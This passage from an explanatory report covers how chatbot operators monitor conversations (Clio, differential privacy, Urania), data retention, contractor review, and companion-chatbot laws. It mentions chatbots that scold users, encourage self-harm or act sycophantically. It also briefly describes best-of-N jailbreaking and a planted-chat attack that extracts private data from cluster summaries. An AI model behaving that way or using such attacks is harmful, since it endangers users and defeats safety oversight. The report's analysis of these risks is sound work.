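5. Clio drops clusters that contain too few chats or too few accounts. A model rates the remaining descriptions for privacy, and Clio removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.
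6. A model arranges the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start with "Writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

A run on 100,000 chats cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so an operator could afford one after every update.

Clio's findings depend on the question used to summarise each chat in the first step. Suppose an update makes a chatbot scold people who ask for help with their debts. If the summaries cover only what the user asked for, these chats will go into a cluster about debt advice that looks the same as before. Summaries of how the chatbot treated the user will mention the scolding, and the chats may then form their own cluster. An analyst looking for misbehaviour therefore has to ask about the chatbot's replies as well as the users' requests.

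### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial chats whose topics they knew, and on samples of real ones.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorting 19,476 artificial chats into 20 ordinary topics | 94% correct (guessing would give 5%) |
| Sorting 19,488 artificial chats into 18 harmful topics | 84% correct |
| Summarising 200 real chats, checked by people | 96% accurate |
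| Removing private information from 5,000 real chats | Present in about 10% of the chats, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions |

Accuracy was above 92% in all 15 languages tested, but Claude both wrote and sorted the artificial chats, and real conversations may be messier. The privacy results also depend on a model's ratings. That model correctly rated about 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the researchers had created the examples with private information by adding invented details to cluster descriptions, and these details may be easier to spot than real leaks.

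A larger gap is that these tests covered only chat topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original paper did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. Those are the questions an operator would ask to find misbehaviour, but there is no published accuracy figure for them.

The descriptions are also likely to be exaggerated. If an analyst asks what went wrong in each chat, Claude will find a fault in every one, however small. Names describing harm are also "slightly preferred" in the instructions for naming clusters. As a result, agreeing with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable" and not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is.

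Comparing clusters over time is risky too, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. A cluster may have doubled since last month only because its boundaries changed. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure behaviour and clusters to generate ideas. In the debt example, an analyst could notice the scolding in a cluster, then have the model answer yes or no to "Did the assistant criticise the user's character?" for chats from before and after the update. The operator could compare the two totals as it compares reports.

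In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use the tool. Each team designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. In the Oxford team's early results, users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, and to be more positive when it was warm. This suggests that the tool can detect how a model treats people, but the correlation does not show whether Claude's tone changed the user's mood or the other way round.

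Anthropic withheld all the pilot's results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading descriptions. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic notes that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats.

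### Abuse that is visible only in bulk

Clio's clearest successes involve misuse by people, not misbehaviour by the model. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company's announcement of the tool, describes a network of automated accounts, found in September 2024, that used Claude to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but clustering them revealed many accounts making similar requests in the same way. Clio also led Anthropic to accounts using one elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and to others reselling access to Claude. In each case, staff investigated the accounts before banning them.

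The company also uses Clio to look for mistakes in its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each chat was, then compared the average rating for each cluster with how often the classifiers had flagged its chats. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The disagreements helped the researchers find chats that the classifiers had wrongly flagged, including requests for CV advice and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

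In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It ran Clio on conversations with that version to look for harms that its tests had missed. An operator could do the same after any update.

These cases do not prove that an operator can catch abuse while keeping everyone anonymous, because Anthropic's safety work uses a different version of Clio, without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that a small number of staff have access to this version and can link its results to individual accounts. Some of them may then read the flagged chats. The version that protects privacy might also have found the spam network, since the network was large, but Anthropic has not reported testing this.

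### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions and on a suitable minimum group size. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. A procedure satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | The data, here a collection of chats |
| D′ | The same data with one person's chats added or removed |
| M | The procedure that turns the data into a published result, partly at random |
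| S | Any set of possible results, such as all reports that mention a rare disease |
| Pr | The probability, given the randomness in M |
| ε (epsilon) | The limit on privacy loss, where smaller means more private |
| e^ε | The most that one person's data can multiply the probability of a result, apart from δ |
| δ (delta) | A tiny allowance for exceptions, such as 0.00001 |

The inequality has to hold for every set of results and every such pair of collections, in both directions. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. A result that had a 10% chance of appearing without a user's data then has at most about an 11% chance with it, so anyone who reads the result learns very little about that user. If ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the guarantee is much weaker.

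The usual way to meet this standard is to add random noise to each count. Suppose an operator wants to publish how many people discussed each topic, and counts each person once, under one topic. With ε at 0.1, it can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, in which larger values in either direction are less likely. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 and falls between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time. The operator then publishes only the noisy counts that are at least 100.

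| Topic | True count | Noise | Noisy count | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 1,000 | −12 | 988 | Yes |
| A very rare disease | 3 | +9 | 12 | No |

The larger group still appears, with an error of just over 1%. The smaller one would need noise of at least +97 to appear, which has a probability of about 1 in 31,000. If a fourth person had asked about the disease, a noisy count of 12 would have required noise of +8 instead of +9. Noise of +8 is more likely than +9 by a factor of e^0.1, the maximum the definition allows.

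An operator could protect its count of reports in the same way, but the noise would make a bad update harder to notice. In the earlier example, 140 reports were four standard deviations above the expected 100. With ε at 0.1, the noise increases the standard deviation from 10 to about 17, which puts 140 reports only 2.3 standard deviations above the expected count. With ε at 1, the noise would hardly matter. It also wouldn't matter much with ε at 0.1 if the service had ten times as many chats, because the noise doesn't grow with the counts.

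### Urania

Adding noise to the size of a cluster does not protect the text that describes it. *Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, presents a system designed to protect both. The system first finds the cluster centres with a differentially private form of k-means, then adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops the small clusters. For each sampled chat, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords, without access to the chats, so a phone number in a chat cannot end up in the description.

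The researchers compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chats. They measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also covered, and had a model choose which system's summary better described a given chat.

| ε for clusters and keywords | Topics covered | Urania's summary preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 91% | Not measured |
| 15 | 72% | 62% |
| 12 | 46% | 65% |
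| 6 | 27% | 69% |
| 3 | 8% | 64% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. The model still chose Urania's summaries in most comparisons, perhaps because they were shorter and more focused. For an operator looking for misbehaviour, though, well-written summaries of common topics don't make up for topics that are missing. In a separate test, the model scored both systems below 1.4 out of 5 on average.

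Even the strongest setting was not very private by the definition's standards. With the smaller amounts for cluster sizes and the keyword list, ε comes to about 5, so one chat could multiply the probability of a result by almost 150. The guarantee also covers only a single chat, so someone who discusses the same illness in 20 chats has weaker protection than someone who mentions it once.

The 2026 study of Gemini's image chats used Urania with a total ε of at most 0.04, which limits the factor to about 1.04. It still produced more than 800 clusters after Tucker-Ray and colleagues excluded those with fewer than 50 conversations. They had 2.1 million chats and were studying popular uses, such as social media trends and product pictures. It seems possible to find patterns that common while maintaining strong privacy. The study does not show that Urania could find an unusual fault in the model.

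### Whether private facts leak

A summary can expose someone even if nobody publishes the chat. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted identifying strings, such as invented email addresses, in many of 3,000 artificial chats. When the cluster summaries quoted the chats, the strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Dropping clusters of fewer than 25 chats and blanking out recognisable details stopped all the leaks, but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. Mehta had designed the filter to recognise strings like the planted ones, an advantage it would not have in real use. It would miss a description such as "the only vet in the village".

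Clio does not quote chats, so it avoids the simplest kind of leak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could still learn private information. They built a local copy of Clio and hid 100 invented medical chats among 1,000 public ones. They assumed the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add chats to the data.

With Claude models running the copy, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts alone. An attacker who guessed only when a summary seemed to reveal the answer guessed for 17% of the targets and was right every time. With weaker models, the figure was as high as 65%. Adding more chats helped, but a better-informed attacker could still expose 2% of the targets among 100,000 chats. Clio's final privacy check approved all 163 of the revealing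 summaries that the researchers gave it.

Differential privacy worked better. When the researchers tried a similar attack on Urania with Claude models and ε at 25, the attacker's confident guesses were right only 48% of the time, because the noise sometimes put the wrong disease in a summary. They regard an ε of 25 as too high for real use. A lower, properly private setting should protect users better, but it would also lose topics, as Liu and colleagues found.

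Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. Anthropic said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London examine the results of its 2026 pilot. In two weeks, they could not identify any user, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

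The company argues that planting chats would be extremely difficult in practice. An outsider would not know when a study was taking place or what it was about, and the planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher involved in a study, or an acquaintance of one, might know its timing and topic, and that the audit did not consider such a person.

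The audit is good evidence that the published clusters are safe from someone who only reads them, but it did not test what happens when someone adds chats. However, the local copy included every target's chat, whereas a real study uses a small random sample. If it includes one chat in 100, there is a 99% chance that the particular conversation an attacker wants is not in it. Sampling makes the attack a poor way to spy on a chosen person, but it does not guarantee the safety of people whose chats are in the sample.

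### Why rare harms disappear

A minimum group size hides any small group, including people who share a rare disease and people who received the same dangerous reply. Suppose an update causes a chatbot to encourage self-harm in 400 of 2 million chats. Those 400 chats began with 20 different subjects, such as exams, divorce or loneliness, with 20 chats on each. If the tool groups chats by subject and drops any group smaller than 50, the harmful chats will never appear as a cluster of their own. A random sample of 250,000 chats would make the problem even harder to find, because it would include only about 50 of the 400.

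The operator can recover some of this by asking one fixed question about every chat, such as whether the reply encouraged self-harm. The 400 cases then form a single group large enough to publish even with noise.

This works even if the detector makes many mistakes. Suppose it catches all 400 cases but also wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless chats. Before the update it marked about 2,000 chats, all of them false positives, and afterwards it marks about 2,400. Only one in six of those is a real case, so the detector would be a poor basis for contacting users. But the standard deviation of the total is only about 45, so a rise of 400 is almost impossible to explain by chance. The false positives matter less in this comparison because they also occurred before the update. The operator still has to check that their rate has not changed, since an update that makes the model write more about mental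 health could also cause more false positives.

Differential privacy cannot reliably reveal a harm that happened to one person, because it requires that no one person's data has much effect on the result. Clio has the same limit, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding one extreme case of misuse. Making either method sensitive enough to find that case would also make it reveal that person's conversation.

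If the model is encouraging self-harm, the operator can withdraw the update for everyone without knowing who the 400 people were. But to offer those people help, the operator needs to know which accounts they used, and an anonymous total doesn't include that.

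## What central monitoring costs in privacy

Reviewers, contractors and courts may later see the records that let an operator help or stop a particular user, including records of people who were never in danger or a danger to others.

### What happens to one chat

A bus driver with bipolar disorder tells ChatGPT late one night that he has stopped taking his lithium and sometimes hopes not to wake up. He uploads a photo of his prescription. By morning he feels better but embarrassed, so he deletes the chat.

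By the time the bus driver presses delete, OpenAI has stored the conversation, and its classifiers have probably scored it for self-harm. A high score may have sent it to a reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the chat disappears from his account immediately and is scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days. If ChatGPT saved the photo to his file library, he has to delete it separately. OpenAI can keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, and it keeps any copy it had already stripped of his identity and detached from his account. He can't tell whether OpenAI had already made such a copy.

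ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of the user's history, and OpenAI doesn't train on them, but it may keep copies for up to 30 days for safety reasons.

OpenAI gives four reasons why its staff and contractors may read a user's chats: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters and to improve its models. Users can opt out of only the last. OpenAI logs each access and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review. That advice works for a credit card number, but the bus driver couldn't have followed it, because his illness was what he wanted to discuss.

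Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, the company may use chats to improve its models if the user has left training on or gives feedback. Giving feedback can therefore override an opt-out from training, as it can with Anthropic's business products.

The same policy lets OpenAI share personal data with authorities, "industry peers" and other third parties for reasons that include a breach of its terms, which the company determines "in our sole discretion". That is much broader than OpenAI's stated threshold for calling the police, which is imminent danger. To know what will happen in practice, users have to rely on this narrower threshold, which OpenAI has already revised once.

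### How long the records last

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a separate time limit for each kind of record. OpenAI's consumer policies give fewer.

| Record | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Chat the user has deleted | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| De-identified copy for training | No fixed limit | Up to 5 years |
| Chat that broke the rules | No fixed limit if OpenAI bans the content or account | Up to 2 years if the system flags it |
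| Risk score for such a chat | No fixed limit | Up to 7 years |

The two- and seven-year limits apply when Anthropic's software flags a chat as breaking the rules, whether or not it did. If the software wrongly flags a novelist's murder scene in December 2026, Anthropic may keep the text until December 2028 and the score until December 2033. For the last five years, Anthropic could have the score without the text that would show it was wrong.

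Keeping records for a long time helps an operator recognise someone who returns after a ban, but keeping the score from a mistaken flag seems harder to justify. Anthropic could delete the score whenever a reviewer dismisses the flag, and delete unreviewed scores when it deletes the conversation text.

Retention periods can be much shorter, at least for businesses. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models connect their software to them through its API. OpenAI normally keeps the API's abuse logs, including the classifiers' results, for up to 30 days, but it can keep them longer to protect its services or other people from harm.

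Companion apps may hold the most intimate records. Eom and colleagues point out that many of these apps earn money from subscriptions instead of selling data to advertisers. The data mostly stays inside the company, which uses it to improve the models that encourage users to disclose more.

### Project Lily

Cox found that only a small team at OpenAI reviews chats for safety, but hundreds of contractors work on Project Lily, the company's programme for improving ChatGPT's replies. The contractors rate and criticise replies to real users, and can see whole conversations.

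The contractors do not see usernames. However, they may see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live. It could therefore reveal the bus driver's location even if he never mentioned it that night.

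OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information from chats before the contractors see them. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Even a low error rate could expose many people. OpenAI has not published the real figures, but in a hypothetical case where 300 contractors each read 50 chats a day and the filter failed on 1% of them, contractors would see identifying details in 150 chats a day.

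Even with a perfect filter, a stranger would still read about the man's illness, because anyone judging whether ChatGPT gave a good reply about lithium needs to know that the user takes it.

The work does have a safety purpose. Some of the documents Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. Users' ratings are a poor guide to these faults, as the GPT-4o update showed, so someone else has to judge the replies. OpenAI could use invented conversations, but people paid to play a distressed user may not write like one. It would be fairer to use real conversations from people who have explicitly agreed to let contractors read them.

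Few users seem to have knowingly agreed to let people read their chats. A person who works with the prompts told Cox they did not think users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. When Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article appeared. OpenAI's help page on consumer data mentions access by "trusted service providers", and users can opt out under "Data controls" in the settings. But users won't look for the setting unless they suspect that people are reading their chats.

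Anthropic told 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that it also uses human review, but only for users who have switched the setting on. It said it removes account identifiers before the review. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats.

European law may require more than a help page. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, before it passes the data on. This duty depends on what the organisation knows about the person, not on what the recipient can work out. Constantin argues that OpenAI therefore can't avoid the duty by hiding usernames from its contractors. The company could reply that its privacy policy already mentions service providers. The dispute would then be about whether an ordinary user could understand from those words that people read the chats.

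### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting most ChatGPT users' conversations. The New York Times and other plaintiffs, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted the conversations preserved as possible evidence. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege* reports that OpenAI had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since mid-May. Some users were angry to learn that chats they had deleted still existed, and one post about it on X drew more than a million views.

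The order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or the replies.

OpenAI called the demand a sweeping overreach and appealed. It reported in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that its duty to keep new chats indefinitely had ended on 26 September 2025. In October it was still storing limited data from April to September, though not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open this data, and only to meet legal obligations. If the bus driver was an American who deleted his chat that July, OpenAI might have kept it for months afterward.

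Preserving a chat is less intrusive than reading it, and OpenAI had not given the preserved data to the New York Times, one of the plaintiffs. But by November the newspaper was demanding 20 million private conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

The lawsuit was not about the affected users or anything they had done. In this case, chats were safest if OpenAI had never recorded them, because an operator can promise in good faith to delete a chat within 30 days and still be unable to do so.

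### Inferring an illness

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives extra protection to information about a person's health. A company needs a legal basis for using any personal data, such as a contract or its own "legitimate interests". To use health data, it must also meet one of a short list of stricter conditions, which includes the person's explicit consent but not legitimate interests. The EU's Court of Justice has held that information can qualify for this protection even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly.

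A self-harm score fits awkwardly into these rules. The bus driver chose to tell ChatGPT about his lithium, but he did not ask OpenAI to estimate his risk of suicide. The estimate is new information about his mental health, and it may be wrong. The system also has to assess many people who are not at risk to find those who are.

OpenAI's European policy cites legal obligations and legitimate interests as its grounds for safety monitoring in general. It also cites the "vital interests" of the user or another person, with alerts about teenagers as an example. The policy lists no separate condition for health data. The vital interests rule for such data is stricter and applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which is usually not the case for someone typing about their medication.

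OpenAI could argue that someone in a suicidal crisis cannot meaningfully consent, or that a risk score is a guess about a message rather than a fact about a person. The second argument gets weaker when the company uses the score to decide to contact a relative. OpenAI might also be able to rely on a national law that permits data processing in the public interest, where one exists.

Asking for explicit consent to a suicide-risk check when someone creates an account would be simpler, but some people who most need the check would refuse it. The law could instead permit a narrow automated check without explicit consent and forbid the company from using the result for anything else. The check could display a crisis line and then discard the score. Sending an alert or asking a reviewer to read the conversation would require a record, so stricter rules should apply from that point.

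Users in Europe already have some rights they could use to test the system. They can ask OpenAI for their personal data, ask it to correct mistakes, and object to processing that relies on legitimate interests. A user who requested every risk score linked to their account would at least find out whether OpenAI regards the scores as personal data.

### Whether people hold back

People may avoid confiding in a chatbot if they know that strangers can read their chats, or that the operator may alert their parents or the police. There is little direct evidence of this chilling effect among chatbot users.

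By contrast, the companion chatbot users Eom and colleagues interviewed were aware of risks to their privacy but continued anyway, which the researchers call "privacy resignation". But the interviews covered only people who had kept using the chatbots, and they don't show what those users left out of their chats.

Most people's openness with ChatGPT is also weak evidence that monitoring does not deter users, because if Cox's source is right, they do not know about the contractors.

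Businesses provide a clearer example, because they read the terms. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including for organisations that previously had zero retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. Their reaction shows that well-informed customers will withhold sensitive material when an operator stores it, but it is little evidence about embarrassment, because these organisations had legal duties to their own customers.

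An operator could measure the effect on ordinary users by clearly telling a random half of them that people may read some chats. It could then compare how often each group discussed health or self-harm, using only group totals. A serious objection to the experiment is that the notice might discourage someone from seeking help. But the notice would be true, and it is odd to protect people by not telling them who reads their conversations.

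### What businesses obtained

Anthropic had a good reason to keep the data. Some attacks are hard to recognize without comparing many requests, which an operator can't do if it discards each one after checking it. The company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and each version may look like an isolated failure. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many harmless-looking requests.

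Anthropic tried to limit the intrusion. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one if, for example, the software had flagged it, and they could not alter the log of their access. These limits did not satisfy customers who had to keep the data under their own control.

On 19 August, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It works as follows:

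1. The conversations stay on the customer's own systems, or OpenAI stores them with encryption keys that only the customer controls.
2. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests.
3. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, but not the text.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the customer.
5. The customer can investigate using its own records and may choose to show OpenAI some of them.

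Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It also promised that eligible customers could use its new Fable 5.1 model with zero retention until the system was ready. Willing reports that the company had talked to more than 100 business customers, many of whom understood the safety argument but still found the policy difficult. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. The customer therefore needs its own staff to handle them.

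"Zero retention" has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, so that a person can review them. It also reserves the right, after warning a customer in writing, to store and read flagged content if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, according to *Zero data retention*, a guide to its coding tool.

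These systems work best when the customer is an organisation and the suspect is an employee or someone using a stolen password, because the organisation wants to catch the culprit and has the text it needs to do so. If the organisation itself is planning an attack, it will not volunteer the evidence, and OpenAI will have to decide what to do from only a category and a severity rating.

The approach is harder to apply to ordinary users, because the customer is usually also the suspect. An alert about a planned murder would go to the person planning it. An alert about suicide could still be useful, since the app could show the user a crisis line or offer to contact a friend. But nobody at OpenAI could read the conversation first, so more of the messages to friends would be false alarms.

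### Designs that let the operator see less

Private Safety Processing still gives the operator a signal. Other designs can give it even less.

An on-device check runs the classifier on the user's phone, so it can display a crisis line without sending a score to anyone. But the check covers only that user's chats, so it cannot find a network of accounts working together, and a determined abuser could use a modified app that skips it. If the main model runs on the operator's servers, the conversation still goes to the operator.

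Sealed computing protects the conversation on the server as well. The user's device encrypts each message so that only an isolated part of the server can decrypt it. The device sends the message only after checking cryptographic proof that the server is running software on an approved public list. The model reads the message and writes its reply inside the sealed area, which the operator's staff cannot inspect. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and the chatbot service Confer use versions of this idea. The user still has to trust the hardware maker and the people who check the software.

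| Design | What the operator can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | Scan the chat and review it for up to 30 days | Train on it or find patterns that take months |
| Zero retention | Check each request as it arrives | Compare requests or review them later |
| Private Safety Processing | Detect patterns and act on a warning | Read the text to see whether the warning is right |
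| On-device check | Show the user help immediately | Learn of the risk, if the check sends nothing back |
| Sealed computing | Run the model and its filters inside the sealed area | Read, store or train on chats |

Some safety work is still possible with sealed computing. The model can refuse to help with a weapon, and a filter in the sealed area can stop a cruel reply. The operator could also use differential privacy, having the software send out totals with random noise added, to find out whether an update had made the model worse. But the operator could no longer connect a warning to a person, so it could not alert parents, ban people for what they wrote or refer them to the police.

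A sealed area could release a conversation when a classifier's score is high enough. Users would then have to trust the threshold and whoever can change it. OpenAI's plan to encrypt chats but pass critical risks to a small team would need a release mechanism like this. Users could more easily trust a public, fixed rule for releasing conversations than one the company could quietly rewrite.

### Should a chat be as private as a visit to the doctor?

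During the dispute over deleted chats, Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" like the legal protection for what people tell a doctor or lawyer. The argument for it is strong in the bus driver's case, because he told ChatGPT about his symptoms for the same reason he might have told a psychiatrist. If he expects a stranger to read his messages, he may not tell either one about his symptoms.

But a privilege of this kind mainly protects people from courts and opposing lawyers. It might have blocked the New York Times' demand for conversations, but it would not have kept Project Lily's hundreds of outside contractors from reading conversations to check whether the chatbot was too flattering. Doctors do not normally share their notes this way. An operator that wants to be treated like a doctor should accept a doctor's duties, including the duty not to use what people confide for unrelated purposes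 without their permission.

Medical confidentiality has exceptions for serious danger, so the comparison with medicine does not rule out detection. But a doctor usually learns of the danger from the patient, while an operator searches everyone's conversations for it. Most people would object to software listening to every medical appointment in the country, even if it occasionally prevented a murder.

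Detection is most justified when it can help users without leaving a record, for example by showing them a crisis line. Keeping a user's score for seven years intrudes much more on their privacy, and the benefit is doubtful unless they have broken a rule. Operators should therefore keep flagged chats for a short period by default and extend it only after a person has confirmed the problem.

It is harder to decide whether to offer fully sealed chats to everybody. Someone planning an attack could use them as easily as someone hiding an illness, and no reviewer would see the warning signs. Still, monitoring already fails to stop a person who moves to another service or runs a model on their own computer. Sealed chats seem easiest to justify for models that would add little to an attacker's abilities. With the most capable models, the operator has a better reason to insist on seeing patterns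 of misuse, though businesses' use of these models has already shown that the operator doesn't always need to read the text.

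## What laws require operators to offer and disclose

Companies introduced most user controls and monitoring systems voluntarily, but laws now require some of them. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, California's first in January 2026, and China's rules in July 2026. In September 2026 California passed a second law with much stricter duties towards children, most of which start in July 2027.

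All of these laws cover companion apps, but it is less clear whether they cover general assistants. California defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. China's rules apply to services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exempt work assistants and study tools that don't offer such interaction.

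### Notices and helplines in California and New York

California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), requires an operator to disclose that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. The operator must always tell users it knows are minors that the chatbot is not human, and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. For users of all ages, it must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

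The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) obliges operators to make "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service. Under the Senate's *Notifications* (2025), operators must also tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Operators need not give the opening notice more than once a day, or suggest a break in either notice.

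Neither law requires a stop button, a way to report a reply, or an answer to a complaint.

Other states have followed. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Idaho's and Nebraska's on 1 July 2027, according to a list by WashU Law. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) noted that most of the 2026 bills require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Oregon and Washington also restrict messages to minors in which the chatbot acts as if the user has abandoned it.

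### China's exit rule

China issued its rules on 10 April 2026, and they came into force on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated them in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 19 requires operators to provide an easy way to leave. If a user asks to leave through the app's window, by voice or by typing a keyword, the operator must promptly stop the service and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. Of these laws, this one comes closest to requiring a dependable stop control, and it protects adults as well as children. The article doesn't define "keyword", so it is unclear whether "I have to go" counts.

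Operators must also remind users of any age about the time after every two hours of continuous use, and display a prominent notice that the replies come from an AI if a user seems too dependent. They must provide a complaints portal with a stated procedure and a reply deadline that they set themselves, and tell users what they decided about their complaints. Under these rules, a user like Allan Brooks would have been entitled to a substantive answer.

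In a crisis, the chatbot must first try to calm the user and encourage them to seek help. If the user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the operator must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must collect at registration. Koh (2026), in *Counter AI chatbot abuse by mandating user feedback channels, transparency*, reported that the draft rules would have required a human to take over any conversation about suicide or self-harm, and that privacy concerns made it unclear how this would work. The final rules don't mention a human takeover, so software could presumably intervene instead.

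The duty to contact someone under the Chinese rules is still far stricter than ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which is optional and involves a person reviewing the conversation first. The rules don't require that review, and they make no exception for users who are in danger from their guardian.

The rules first affected product design. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) describes how Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down their user-made characters around 15 July. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on 30 June. Doubao alone had about 345 million monthly users. The shutdowns, which followed a rule against emotional dependence, abruptly ended many users' attachments, and some people lost characters modelled on dead relatives with ten days' notice.

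ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed those users to its companion app Maoxiang. Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that the app "may" check ages, and its restricted mode for minors was off by default. Many smaller apps kept running as before.

### Adam's Law

In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that he thought might effectively ban children from using chatbots (DLA Piper, 2025). On 10 September 2026, he signed a narrower law, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the law, according to Lecher's (2026) *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

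An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children under 18. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for children from July 2027:

- No more than one hour in a single session.
- No more than two hours a day on all of the operator's companion chatbots.
- No memory of earlier conversations.
- No push notifications.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Few families may link their accounts, but this rule could encourage more to do so, because a teenager who wants more than two hours will need a parent's help. The teenager may also switch to another company's chatbot to get another two hours.

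If the operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. A working helpline button alone would satisfy this part of the law, although Lecher reported that operators will have to alert parents. An operator that alerts a parent must tell the child. It may not alert a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, as it might for a teenager with an abusive father.

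The law also covers whether people can find the controls. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their safety features on representative groups of children and parents. Operators must also provide a channel for third parties, such as teachers, to report a risk to a child, but the law sets no deadline for replying. Families can sue over harm from failures in the crisis protocol, the default settings or the chatbot's conduct, but not over a missing reporting channel or controls that people can't find.

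The second law repeals the first one's rules for minors on 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, neither law will require a break reminder for anyone.

### The duties compared

| Duty | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law (children) | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
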